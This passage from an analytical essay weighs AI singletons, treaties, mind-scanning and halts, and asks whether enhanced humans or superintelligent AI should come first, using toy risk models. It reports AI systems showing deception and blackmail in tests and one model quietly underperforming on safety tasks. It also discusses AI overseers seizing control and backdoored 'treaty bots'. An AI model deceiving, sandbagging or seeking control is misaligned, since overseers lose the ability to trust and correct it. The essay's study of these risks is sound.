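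*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) calls the most dangerous kind of discovery a "recipe for ruin", a simple and inexpensive method that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that someone will eventually discover one under present institutions, but offers this as an opinion, not a proof, and observes that people's views on the matter seem to follow their training. Physicists and chemists have a sense of how much destructive power ordinary matter may hold, which most economists lack. Nielsen also warns that technologies for amplifying human intelligence might help against a rogue AI but also create new opportunities for misuse.

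If such recipes exist, the world needs much better protection than it has. Bostrom proposed stronger preventive policing and global governance. Humans could in principle provide both, though people would lose much of their privacy. His hypothesis supports the fear of aggressors, but it doesn't show that only an AI could restrain them.

### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

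Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a friendly superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and an upload that improves itself until it can dominate everyone else. In his paper on evolution, he adds a stable alliance of leading powers. A singleton could also arise without a central office if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere.

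A code of conduct can be self-enforcing if its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose two followers gain 3 points each from a deal, two outsiders gain 2 each, and a mixed pair gain 1 each. If a share *x* of the population follows the code and people meet at random, a follower expects 1 + 2*x* points from a deal and an outsider expects 2 − *x*. Once more than a third of people have joined, followers expect more than outsiders, so even selfish people have a reason to join. The incentive fails for someone who can fake membership, or who is powerful enough to take things without making deals.

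All these arrangements can solve problems that many independent powers cannot. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a rush to colonise space that would use up the resources everyone wanted. Evolution is the hardest case, because a country that gave up output to protect leisure and conscious life might abandon the policy once it saw it would fall behind. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can accept being less productive than it could be.

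Bostrom considers whether people could instead prevent ruthless competitors from appearing. Uploads could check every copy for errors, and biological parents could screen embryos for mutations. But people also change as they grow up, learn and enhance themselves, and only a static society that banned experiments could rule out every dangerous change. Besides, some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could.

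A singleton defined this broadly is almost bound to be necessary for lasting peace, because nearly any arrangement that reliably restrained everyone would count as one. But the broad definition also makes it much harder to believe that only an AI could keep the peace, because that claim requires ruling out every possible government, alliance and moral code.

Some of these alternatives are a long way off. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it finds trying to build weapons, but it cannot force anyone to stop. Bostrom thinks a singleton of some kind will more likely than not emerge eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international organisations. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world government that lasted a million years would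 exist for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

### Treaties between powerful rivals

Groups have often managed a shared problem without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They watched one another and needed no police. Assadi offers this and the international campaign to protect the ozone layer as evidence that coordination does not require a government. Both had advantages that a treaty among posthumans might lack. In Alanya, for example, fishers could see a rival in the wrong spot, and no single cheat could ruin everyone else.

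Intelligent rivals may still fight because they cannot trust each other's claims or promises. Two countries might agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and give it 60% of the disputed land instead of fighting. But the stronger country could then use its new land to demand more. Expecting this, the weaker country might prefer to fight while it still had a 40% chance.

Countries could make some promises believable by depositing money with a neutral party, which they would forfeit if caught cheating. In the enhancement race described earlier, a country that secretly broke a treaty gained 3 points. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a deposit of more than 6 points would make cheating unprofitable. If they caught only a tenth, the deposit would have to exceed 30 points. No deposit would deter a country that could win permanent control of everything, since it could take the money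 back.

Better technology might help rivals check each other's claims. Cryptographers can already prove some statements without revealing the information behind them, and a state might one day use such a method to prove that it could retaliate against an attack without showing where its missiles are. Another proposal is for two rivals to build a "treaty bot" together, an AI that would enforce their agreement but not rule over them.

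Either builder might hide a flaw in the machine. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear warhead inspection software that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have pretended to dismantle weapons it kept. More intelligent engineers would be better at both finding and inventing such tricks.

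### Reading and binding minds

Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so, by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Such promises would be much firmer than any between present-day governments. They would work far better for uploads than for biological people, whose brains nobody can read in enough detail. But even an upload's mind might be hard to read. Assadi argues that when AIs learn instead of following written rules, their code may be no more transparent to them than our brains are to us. The same could be true of a copied brain.

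An imperfect scan would still be useful, but it would accuse many innocent people. Suppose that one enhanced person in 1,000 is a would-be aggressor, and that a scan detects 99% of aggressors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million people, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 aggressors and miss 10. It would also flag 9,990 harmless people, so only about 9% of those it flagged would be dangerous. A government could reasonably keep people who failed the scan away from virus laboratories. But if it rewrote their motives, it would inflict the kind of harm it feared from aggressors, and about ten of every eleven people it harmed would be innocent.

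Bostrom's "safety pacts" deal with people who change for the worse after a scan has cleared them. Before enhancing yourself, you give someone you trust the power to reverse the change if they judge that your earlier self would not have approved of it. An upload could give this power to an unmodified copy of itself.

A pact works only if the overseer remembers where the person started. Suppose someone makes 100 changes, each preserving 99% of what they cared about. An overseer who compared each version only with the one before might approve them all, though just 37% of the original values would remain. Comparing every version with the first would prevent this but would also block moral progress. Yudkowsky makes a related point about letting the past veto the future, which is that most abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000 and might have doubted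 whether abolition was worth it.

The enhanced person may also become clever enough to fool or overpower the overseer, which is a reason to make changes small and slow. Children born from selected embryos have no earlier self to consult. Nobody planning an attack would sign a pact voluntarily, so other people would have to require one as a condition of trade or access to dangerous equipment.

### Defence without a ruler

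Defence is the only alternative that does not amount to a singleton. According to Nielsen, whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on what people have already prepared. A virus that kills most of one population may not harm an immune one, and a missile shield is worth far more if engineers finish it before many countries have missiles. Enhanced scientists could therefore make the world safer by working on defences first. But Nielsen also allows for recipes that no defence could stop. One might be a way to make self-replicating machines that spread across the planet, and the only protection then would be to prevent anyone from developing it.

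Nobody knows whether the most advanced technology would favour attackers or defenders. Yudkowsky thought it could go either way, and Assadi leaves the question open. The expansion of the universe may eventually favour defenders, since it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another within tens of billions of years. But communities would have to survive until then, and be willing to give up comforts now for safety later.

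Defence also does nothing for people trapped inside an abusive community. Outsiders could refuse to trade with a community that did not admit inspectors, but a community of uploads with its own power supply might need nothing from them. Outsiders would have to act before it sealed itself off, for example by making inspection a condition of owning enough computing power to run large numbers of minds. Inspection is easier with biological people, who take up space, need food and can try to escape. A single upload could hide its victims in a computer at home, so preventing all such cruelty would mean inspecting every computer, which would require far more surveillance than guarding a limited number of virus laboratories.

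### Whether an AI would be a better guardian

The best reasons to want an AI in charge are speed and scale. To an upload that thought a thousand times faster than biological people, a six-month trial would feel like 500 years. No human police force could watch trillions of minds either. An overseer for such a world would therefore have to be software.

Keeping the peace would not require an AI designed from scratch, because fast uploads could police other fast uploads, as in Shulman's idea of a civil service made from copies of one carefully tested mind. But power might corrupt these uploads, as it might other humans, so the case for an AI designed from scratch depends on Yudkowsky's claim that it would be different.

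That claim has two problems. First, an AI could seek power without any evolved love of it, because control over resources and rivals helps with almost any goal. Second, Yudkowsky was imagining a mind whose makers understood every motive they gave it. Today's developers instead train AIs on human writing and reward them for success, and this training has already produced deception and blackmail in tests.

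He was also comparing an ideal AI with ordinary human rulers. With elections, courts and term limits, people do not have to rely on one ruler's virtue. These protections often fail, and a world government would have no free countries outside it to expose or resist it. But a fair comparison would be between the AI that people could build and the best human institutions they could build.

The Sysop Scenario is like drawing one card and then closing the deck. If every card had a 0.1% chance of being bad, one draw would be safer than a thousand. But the first attempt at an all-powerful AI could be far riskier than that. If it had an 80% chance of going wrong, a thousand enhanced agents with no policing would be safer, since the formula puts their total risk at 63%. If steadily improving policing could hold the total risk to 18%, an AI overseer would have to be less than 18% likely to go wrong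 to be worth building, even before counting what people would lose by living under it. Yudkowsky and Soares now think that nearly all attempts with present methods would produce a misaligned superintelligence. On their view, the card analogy is a reason not to build an AI overseer until someone has solved alignment.

### Mistakes that nobody could correct

When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, other countries can overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. Inventions from abroad still reach it, and its citizens can see from other countries' success that life could be better. Bostrom warns that none of this would help if a singleton went bad, because nothing would exist outside it. With good enough surveillance and control over minds, it might last forever. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping many different societies within it, but a bad one would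 have no reason to do so.

An AI singleton could cause permanent harm without being a tyrant. To enforce a rule against coercion, it would have to decide what counts as coercion. It would need a view on whether parents may choose a child's genes, whether a much cleverer person may persuade a simpler one, and which programs are conscious and can suffer. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that serves every individual's own wishes. Babies do not wish to become adults in any sense adults would recognise, so an AI that took the rule literally might help them grow into something else. If programmers fixed such a rule at the start, their mistake would be permanent.

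His 2004 proposal was meant to avoid this. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and otherwise leave options open. The first version would mainly determine what should replace it, so that the programmers' errors would not be final.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the proposal has dangers of its own. If 80% of people were still selfish after this idealisation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Instead he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI took over and could only accept or reject it. The programmers could switch the AI off until the final decision, but would have no special power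 after that. The Last Judge would have to tell a terrible future from a merely strange one, and Yudkowsky expected even a good future to contain something that would horrify people today.

Human institutions often make mistakes, but most are not permanent, because rulers die and voters change their minds. A world government of enhanced people who did not age, with police who never rebelled, would lose much of that advantage. How easily its subjects could replace a proposed singleton therefore matters more than whether a human or a machine runs it.

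### Living under an overseer

A reader, Samantha Atkins, asked Yudkowsky why humanity should not improve itself instead of relying on an AI from outside. He answered that the best solution he could imagine was for the AI to give humanity breathing space to grow up. As people became wiser, their actual votes would come closer to what the AI predicted they would want, until they could govern themselves directly. He added that humans would have built the AI, so humanity would still be solving its own problem.

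On this view, AI oversight is a temporary guardianship that enhancement would help to end. But enhancement also makes people more dangerous to one another, so they could most need restraint just when they were most able to govern themselves. The AI would have to decide whether to give up its oversight, and the right decision would depend on whether people's judgement had grown as fast as their power.

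In his 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that set up a world with better rules, faded into the background like a law of nature, and vanished when nobody needed it any more. He stressed that this was only his guess and that he had no right to program it into an AI. He argued that people already live under rules they never chose, such as the one that makes them grow old and die, so better rules would not amount to having a god over them.

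But unlike the laws of nature, the AI would have been built by a particular group of programmers. Robin Hanson answered in the comments that many people would see an attempt to put the world under such an AI, however well-meant, as an act of war against them. He added that if the AI took two years to become dominant and others noticed it after one, they would have a year in which to destroy it. The project could therefore start a war, and that risk has to be added to the risk of misalignment. If there were a 10% chance of a catastrophic war over the AI and, when there was no war, a 20% chance that it turned out misaligned, the total risk would be 28%, even if the AI kept perfect peace in every other case.

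Secrecy would avoid the war only by denying everyone else a say. Open agreement among the major powers would be safer and fairer. But if those powers could agree on who should rule them and check that nobody was cheating, they would already have much of the coordination that the AI was supposed to provide.

### AI with less authority

AI could help to keep the peace without ruling. Even in 2001, Yudkowsky thought that trustworthy AIs would calm the world considerably as researchers and advisers. An AI could work on protection against dangerous technology but refuse to design weapons, and people might come to trust its advice in disputes because it had no stake in them. Other AI tools could search for treaty violations or respond to attacks too fast for humans to handle, while courts and elected governments decided the rules.

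Such tools would still need good values, or at least reliable obedience, but a failure in one would be less likely to be irreversible. They would also make their operators more powerful. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient AI would obey a doomsday cult as readily as it would obey anyone else, and that the danger comes from how much power a system confers, whoever controls it. A government with AI inspectors that nobody could evade would have to let other people inspect it.

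## Which should come first, enhanced humans or superintelligent AI

The order matters even to someone who wants both enhanced people and a superintelligent AI, because whichever comes first will affect how safely people can develop the other. A trustworthy AI could check genetic changes for hidden harms and restrain enhanced people who became dangerous. But enhanced researchers might be the only people able to make an AI trustworthy. Yudkowsky has defended both orders, and his reasons for switching show what the choice depends on.

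### The case for AI first

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky compared AI with other dangerous technologies, mainly nanotechnology, by which he meant machines built molecule by molecule. He thought the choice of which to develop first should depend less on which was riskier than on how much success with one would help with the other. He concluded that AI should come first, because a safe AI would help people survive nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe.

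Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 30% risk if people face it alone but only 5% if a safe AI helps them. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 56% if nanotechnology comes first (0.7 × 0.8) and 76% if AI does (0.8 × 0.95). Developing AI first would still be better if AI were the more dangerous technology, because the order changes only the risk from nanotechnology.

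Yudkowsky also argued that delay would make AI more dangerous. Computers were getting faster every year, which reduced the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it friendly. The longer the world waited, the more likely careless people were to build one first.

This argument compared AI with nanotechnology, not with human enhancement. Enhanced researchers might help to align an AI, which nanomachines could not do, so the risk from AI would no longer be the same whichever came first.

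### How Yudkowsky changed his position

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepted that successful human enhancement would make a friendly AI easier to build and would help with other dangers. He had little confidence that AI was the easier or safer option, and wrote that he might change careers if someone found a way of enhancing people that was easy, safe and powerful enough to matter. He worked on AI mainly because he expected enhancement to arrive too late.

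To explain why, he imagined someone trying to make a jumbo jet by enlarging a living bird in small steps, without ever harming it. Nobody could enlarge the bird that far without a theory of flight, even though starting with a bird seems to avoid the need for one. Similarly, engineers who could copy a human brain into a computer and safely improve it would already have more computing power than a brain and detailed knowledge of how neurons process information. They could probably have built an AI sooner, with less of both.

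The comparison works well against uploads but less well against embryo selection, which needs no theory of how the brain thinks. Yudkowsky separately objected to modest enhancement because raising an ordinary person's IQ to 140 would not give humanity any ability it lacked. He argued that the money might do more good if it persuaded very able existing people to work on the problem, and that only raising someone well above the best living scientists would bring new abilities.

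He expected large changes to be dangerous for the person enhanced as well as for everyone else. Brains evolved to work within a narrow range, and even a chemical imbalance can cause severe mental illness. A malicious enhanced person might be clever enough to build a self-improving AI that served only its maker. But a kind person already has the moral instincts that an AI's designers would have to supply.

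Yudkowsky has changed his mind far more about how hard alignment is than about how fast enhancement could be. In 2001 he expected that making an AI friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the AI. In 2025 he and Soares wrote in *If Anyone Builds It* that humans were nowhere close to a solution and could not reliably tell when they had found one. They still do not think enhancement could win a race against AI.

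In 2008 he also rejected any plan that would end in catastrophe if enhancement took longer than AI. He now answers that objection by demanding a halt, without which his present plan would have the same fault.

### The case for enhancement first

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposed "differential technological development", the rule that people should slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it (quoted in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, 2022). The rule favours enhancement first if enhanced people would do more to make AI safe than to make it powerful. Yudkowsky followed much the same rule in 2001, when he wanted to speed up friendly AI so that it arrived before nanotechnology. The rule can therefore support either order, depending on which technology someone expects to protect people from the other.

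Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced researchers would be able to tell whether they had solved a problem before testing the answer, an ability ordinary researchers lack. Alchemists sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Scientists today also cling to mistaken theories, but they usually survive the experiment that proves them wrong, whereas a team that made such a mistake with a superintelligence might not.

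Yudkowsky and Soares offer Albert Einstein as evidence that people can sometimes do better. He worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, decades before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. They hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they would not.

But Einstein also spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. His intelligence did not protect him from misplaced confidence, and the research on myside bias suggests he was not unusual. If enhancement raised IQ without improving people's judgement of their own ideas, they might only pursue mistaken ideas faster. The plan therefore depends on good judgement of one's own ideas, a trait nobody yet knows how to select for, although a large group of very able people could still catch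 many of one another's errors.

### Whether enhanced people would speed up dangerous research

Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of this question. Besides his point that good outcomes need more ideas than bad outcomes do, he gives three arguments about what enhanced people would want.

He expects enhanced humans to bring abundance, which would weaken the motive for building a dangerous AI. People now hope that AI will cure cancer and slow ageing. If millions of geniuses were already doing that, there would be less reason to take that risk. But the geniuses would take decades to grow up, while AI companies can offer investors and patients something now.

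Benson-Tilsen also thinks more intelligent AI researchers would understand the danger better, much as someone with a strong grasp of exponential growth notices a pandemic's danger from its first thousand cases. Most of these researchers do not want to die. He accepts that people are good at not understanding what they are paid to ignore, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. However, people sometimes go ahead with something even when they understand the danger.

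The remaining argument is about status. An AI researcher today can dismiss critics as less clever or less well informed. Researchers would find that much harder if there were thousands of people who were plainly more able than them and knew the field, and nearly all of those people said the work should stop.

Critics object that many enhanced people would work on dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen answers that changing a society that rewards such work is itself a hard problem, which is another reason to want more brainpower. One could give the same answer to almost any objection, and it works only if enhanced people fix the problem before their work on AI makes it fatal.

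In the second part of his essay, he tries to find the best reasons to think he is wrong. He does not believe all of them, but says some give him pause. The most important one depends on a distinction between two kinds of AI research. "Red" research applies proven methods on a huge scale, with large data centres and well-paid staff. "Blue" research looks for new theoretical ideas, and a few people with ordinary computers can do it.

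Red research depends mostly on money and equipment, so enhancement would speed it up less. Governments can also detect it, because large data centres need a lot of power and specialised chips. Blue research depends on hard ideas, so it would gain the most from enhancement. It is also very difficult to regulate or even define, and a treaty that closed every large data centre would barely affect it. Passing laws and treaties depends less on brilliant ideas than on persuading large numbers of people, which enhancement might speed up much less.

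Alignment research also needs brilliant ideas, but Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why it might gain less from extra brainpower than research that makes AI more capable. Alignment research is harder to divide among many people, one discovery less often leads to the next, and it may rely more on abilities that IQ tests do not measure. He suspects that it needs extremely able people, whereas capabilities research can also use people who are merely very bright.

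The shape of the bell curve is a partial answer to this last worry. Suppose that ten million children a year gained 15 IQ points. Each year's births would add about 1.4 million people with IQs above 130, or 0.7% of the number alive now. They would add only about 13,000 people with IQs above 160, but that is more than 5% of the current number. A moderate gain for many people would therefore increase the number of people above 160 about seven times as fast, in percentage terms, as the number above 130.

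That would favour alignment over red research if Benson-Tilsen is right about what each needs. It would not favour alignment over blue research, which needs the same extremely able people and already employs many more of them than alignment does. Much would depend on where the new people chose to work. AI companies offer money and status, and talented people have kept joining them despite recent warnings about extinction. Closing the companies before enhanced children grew up would remove much of that attraction.

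Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a selected team in a well-designed institution, which could direct its members to safety research. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could have enhancement, because he thinks restricting it to chosen people would be largely unworkable and morally doubtful. The two plans need different evidence, because a selected team could make AI safer even if most enhanced people would not choose safety work, but with open access the choices of the whole enhanced population matter.

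### A model of the choice

A short formula can combine these considerations. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if people build superintelligent AI without enhancing anyone first, and *b* the risk if enhanced people build it later. Let *e* be the risk from enhancement itself, *s* the yearly risk from everything else, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and *T* the number of years that enhancement would delay AI. Enhancement first gives humanity a better chance of survival if:

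(1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)^*T*(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*

Suppose *a* is 20%, *b* is 5%, *e* is 3% and the delay is 40 years. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, enhancement first gives an 85% chance of survival, against 80% for AI first. If the background risk is 0.4% a year, enhancement first gives only 78.5%, so AI first is better. Nobody can measure the background risk accurately enough to tell those two cases apart.

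The next table shows how high the yearly background risk could be before AI first became the better choice. It keeps *e* at 3%.

| AI risk without enhanced people | AI risk with them | Highest background risk, 20-year delay | Highest background risk, 40-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 20% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 7.6% | 3.9% |

Someone who thinks AI is only 5% likely to end in catastrophe has almost no reason to wait for enhanced humans, since enhancement and the delay would add about as much risk as they removed. Someone who puts the risk at 90% should wait even if the world is very dangerous and enhanced people are as likely to fail as to succeed. Much of the dispute about which should come first is therefore about how hard alignment is. If enhanced people would make AI more dangerous, so that *b* was higher than *a*, waiting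 for them would always be a mistake.

The formula treats all other dangers as constant, but some begin with a particular invention. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* calls these "step risks", a term from Bostrom's book. Synthetic biology, for example, might one day let almost anyone cause a global catastrophe. An aligned superintelligence that arrived earlier could help people through that period, whereas a long delay would leave them without that help. In the case where enhancement first wins by 85% to 80%, an extra step risk of 6% during the delay would reverse the result.

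Enhanced people might reduce such risks too, but mostly near the end of the delay, because they would spend the first decades as embryos, children and students. They might also increase the risks, as Persson and Savulescu feared.

### If AI arrives anyway

So far the model assumes that nobody builds a superintelligence during the delay. Let *q* be the chance that a halt lasts the whole 40 years, and suppose that if the halt fails, a secret or hurried project builds the AI. Such an AI would probably be more dangerous than one that companies built openly, because its makers would face less outside scrutiny and would fear discovery.

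Take the case in which AI first gives an 80% chance of survival and a successful halt gives 85%. If a broken halt left only a 50% chance, the halt would be worth attempting only if:

0.85*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 0.8

This requires *q* to be at least 86%, so the chance of the halt failing would have to stay below about 0.4% a year, and few international agreements are that reliable.

The answer is very different for someone who thinks the risk is 90% without enhanced people and 50% with them. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, building AI first gives a 10% chance of survival, and a successful halt gives about 45%. Even if a broken halt left only a 5% chance of survival, trying would be worthwhile if the halt had at least a 13% chance of lasting. This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares can be quite unsure that their plan would work and still prefer it.

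Funding enhancement research doesn't require delaying AI. Benson-Tilsen argues for funding it because AI may take longer to develop than expected, a reason that applies even without a halt. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would help much during a race, because even researchers more able than Einstein would probably be unable to solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence in the few years before a careless competitor finished.

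### The cost of waiting to people alive now

Delaying superintelligence affects individual lives as well as the survival of the species. People are dying of old age and disease, and a superintelligence might be able to save them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

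He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

About 55 million people die each year, so the model's 40-year delay would mean roughly 2.2 billion deaths, mostly of people alive today. If a successful AI would have prevented them all, building it now with a 20% risk of killing everyone would mean an expected 1.6 billion deaths among today's eight billion people. Waiting would mean the 2.2 billion deaths plus a 15% chance of losing everyone else, or about 3.1 billion expected deaths. By this measure, building AI first is much better, although enhancing humans first gives the species a better chance of surviving.

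If the risk is 90%, waiting is better by both measures. Building AI now would kill 7.2 billion people on average, compared with about 5.4 billion deaths from the delay. Bostrom's perspective therefore favours speed mainly when the risk is moderate or when waiting would reduce it slowly. The calculation also favours building AI first because it assumes that an AI would end death at once and that doctors would discover nothing useful in the meantime.

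In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside which timing would minimise existential risk, and that an overall judgement would have to include other considerations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, and writes that it shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

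Even a cautious society might not wait until the risk was close to zero. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Its author therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always lower the total risk. A company willing to accept a 10% risk might launch as soon as better techniques brought the risk down to that level. Safety advances by enhanced researchers could likewise lead an unrestrained company to launch sooner, without making the launch any safer.

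### Enhanced people in place of AI researchers

Several proposals try to avoid a strict choice about which comes first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses using "enhanced human labor" for alignment research, possibly from uploads or other forms of enhancement. He compares it with an "alignment MVP", an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to take over the research. Building such an AI probably requires some success at giving AIs human-like values. Enhanced people might have those values from the start and still be better at the research than anyone alive.

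Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger objection to relying on AI. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human scientists can't would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. GPT-6 Astra has already done worse work on safety tasks without disclosing it, and researchers in that field have no known answers to check against for the hardest questions.

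Carlsmith notes that people who expect even a trustworthy AI researcher to fail at alignment need to explain why enhanced humans would succeed. They could reply that they distrust the AI's motives, not its ability, so researchers with human motives would be an improvement. But if the problem is too hard for either kind of researcher, the delay would have to continue.

One reader suggested to Carlsmith that humanity could keep improving itself carefully, perhaps forever, and never build a separate superintelligent AI. Carlsmith agreed that people could get the benefits of superintelligence that way. This would remove *b* from the model, but the halt on building such an AI would have to be permanent. With even a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the halt would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

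### Using limited AI to speed up enhancement

*If Anyone Builds It* allows for AI tools designed only for biology. These would shorten the laboratory work but not childhood, so a long delay would still be necessary.

Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, considers a more ambitious mixture of the two paths. He thinks an early general AI could quickly develop whole brain emulation. Uploads would not need to grow up, and they could improve much further than genetically enhanced people. He finds this a relatively promising use of early AI.

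This plan would make the 40-year wait much shorter, but people would have to trust a general AI to design human minds before they had solved alignment. The developers would then have to stop improving the AI while the uploads worked, just when a rival could gain most by continuing. The research might also produce a brain-like AI before it produced an upload, a danger that Benson-Tilsen acknowledges.

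Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives a more general version of this warning. Someone with only part of the knowledge needed to upload and improve a person could use it to modify living brains, connect brains to computers or build an AI. People who fund the research for one purpose cannot be sure that others will not use it for another.

### Joining people to AI

In *We have to Upgrade*, Jed McCaleb proposed in 2023 that people use brain implants to become superintelligent themselves. He expected AI to escape human control in about six years and the implants to take about 15, a gap of about nine years. A commenter who had left a doctorate in neuroscience thought AI would have to be delayed by about 20 years, and that lengthening the delay would be easier than speeding up enhancement.

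Shulman replied to McCaleb that enhancement could help with alignment if many people had it before general AI arrived, but that it would not let them keep up with AI afterwards. The AI part of a combined mind would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, so within weeks or months the combined mind would basically be an AI. Even at a slower pace, if the two parts began with equal ability and the AI part doubled every six months, the brain would supply less than a thousandth of the total after five years.

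He also doubted that implants would help people control an AI. Nobody should give an AI they distrust the power to read and change their brain, and a trustworthy AI would understand ordinary speech well enough. People are limited mainly by how fast they think, not how fast they can communicate. But implants could be useful before then if they let the leaders of the United States and China prove to each other that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty.

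Erler and Müller expect demand for merging with AI to grow, because narrow AI systems may make people feel obsolete at work and even in moral decisions. They add that the technical obstacles are large enough for ordinary AI tools to remain the main way of extending human ability for some time. A society that counted on merging might therefore let AI advance before people were able to merge with it.

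### Whether a halt could last long enough

Plans to enhance humans first usually require halting AI development for several decades, which Yudkowsky long considered impossible. In 2001 he called proposals to give up AI implausible, because "we" are not united enough to decide such things. Even if most countries agreed, computers would keep improving until a country outside the agreement could build an AI, then a small group, and finally one person in a basement. He suggested that anyone who thought a worldwide ban could work should first abolish nuclear weapons. A ban that only partly worked would put people who cared less about safety in the lead.

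Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter explains the problem by how many people have to cooperate. A few people can speed up a technology they like, but slowing one down takes a majority of those involved, and stopping one takes nearly everyone. Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky answered that he did not see how any law he could reasonably make would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

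He now wants a halt anyway, and one is more practical than it was in 2001 because the most advanced models need enormous data centres, which governments can find and close. Progress in blue research would gradually make a halt harder to enforce by reducing the computing that a dangerous AI needs.

Suppose such an AI now needs 100,000 times as much computing power as anyone could hide. If better methods halved that requirement every year, a secret project could build one after about 17 years. For the halt to last 40 years, each halving would have to take at least 2.4 years, even if hidden computers never improved. Governments would therefore probably have to restrict chips and some theoretical research as well as data centres. Enhanced theorists would make this harder if some of them began working on AI before the others had solved alignment.

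A 2026 proposal from people who take the danger seriously asks for a delay much shorter than 40 years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal's six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They would do this by slowing research, requiring AI companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

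That delay would help alignment research and give governments time to prepare, but it would end too early for genetic enhancement. If the first strongly enhanced children were born between 2032 and 2037, they would be three to eight years old in 2040. Spreading power more widely would also make it less likely that one company could dominate the world, but more companies and countries would then have to agree to any later halt.

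Governments might find it easier to agree to a short halt and renew it than to promise 40 years at once. If they began with ten years and had an 80% chance of agreeing to each of three ten-year renewals, the halt would have a 51% chance of lasting 40 years. That would be enough to justify the attempt for someone who puts the risk from AI at 90%, and so needs only a 13% chance, but not for someone who puts the risk at 20%, and so needs an 86% chance.
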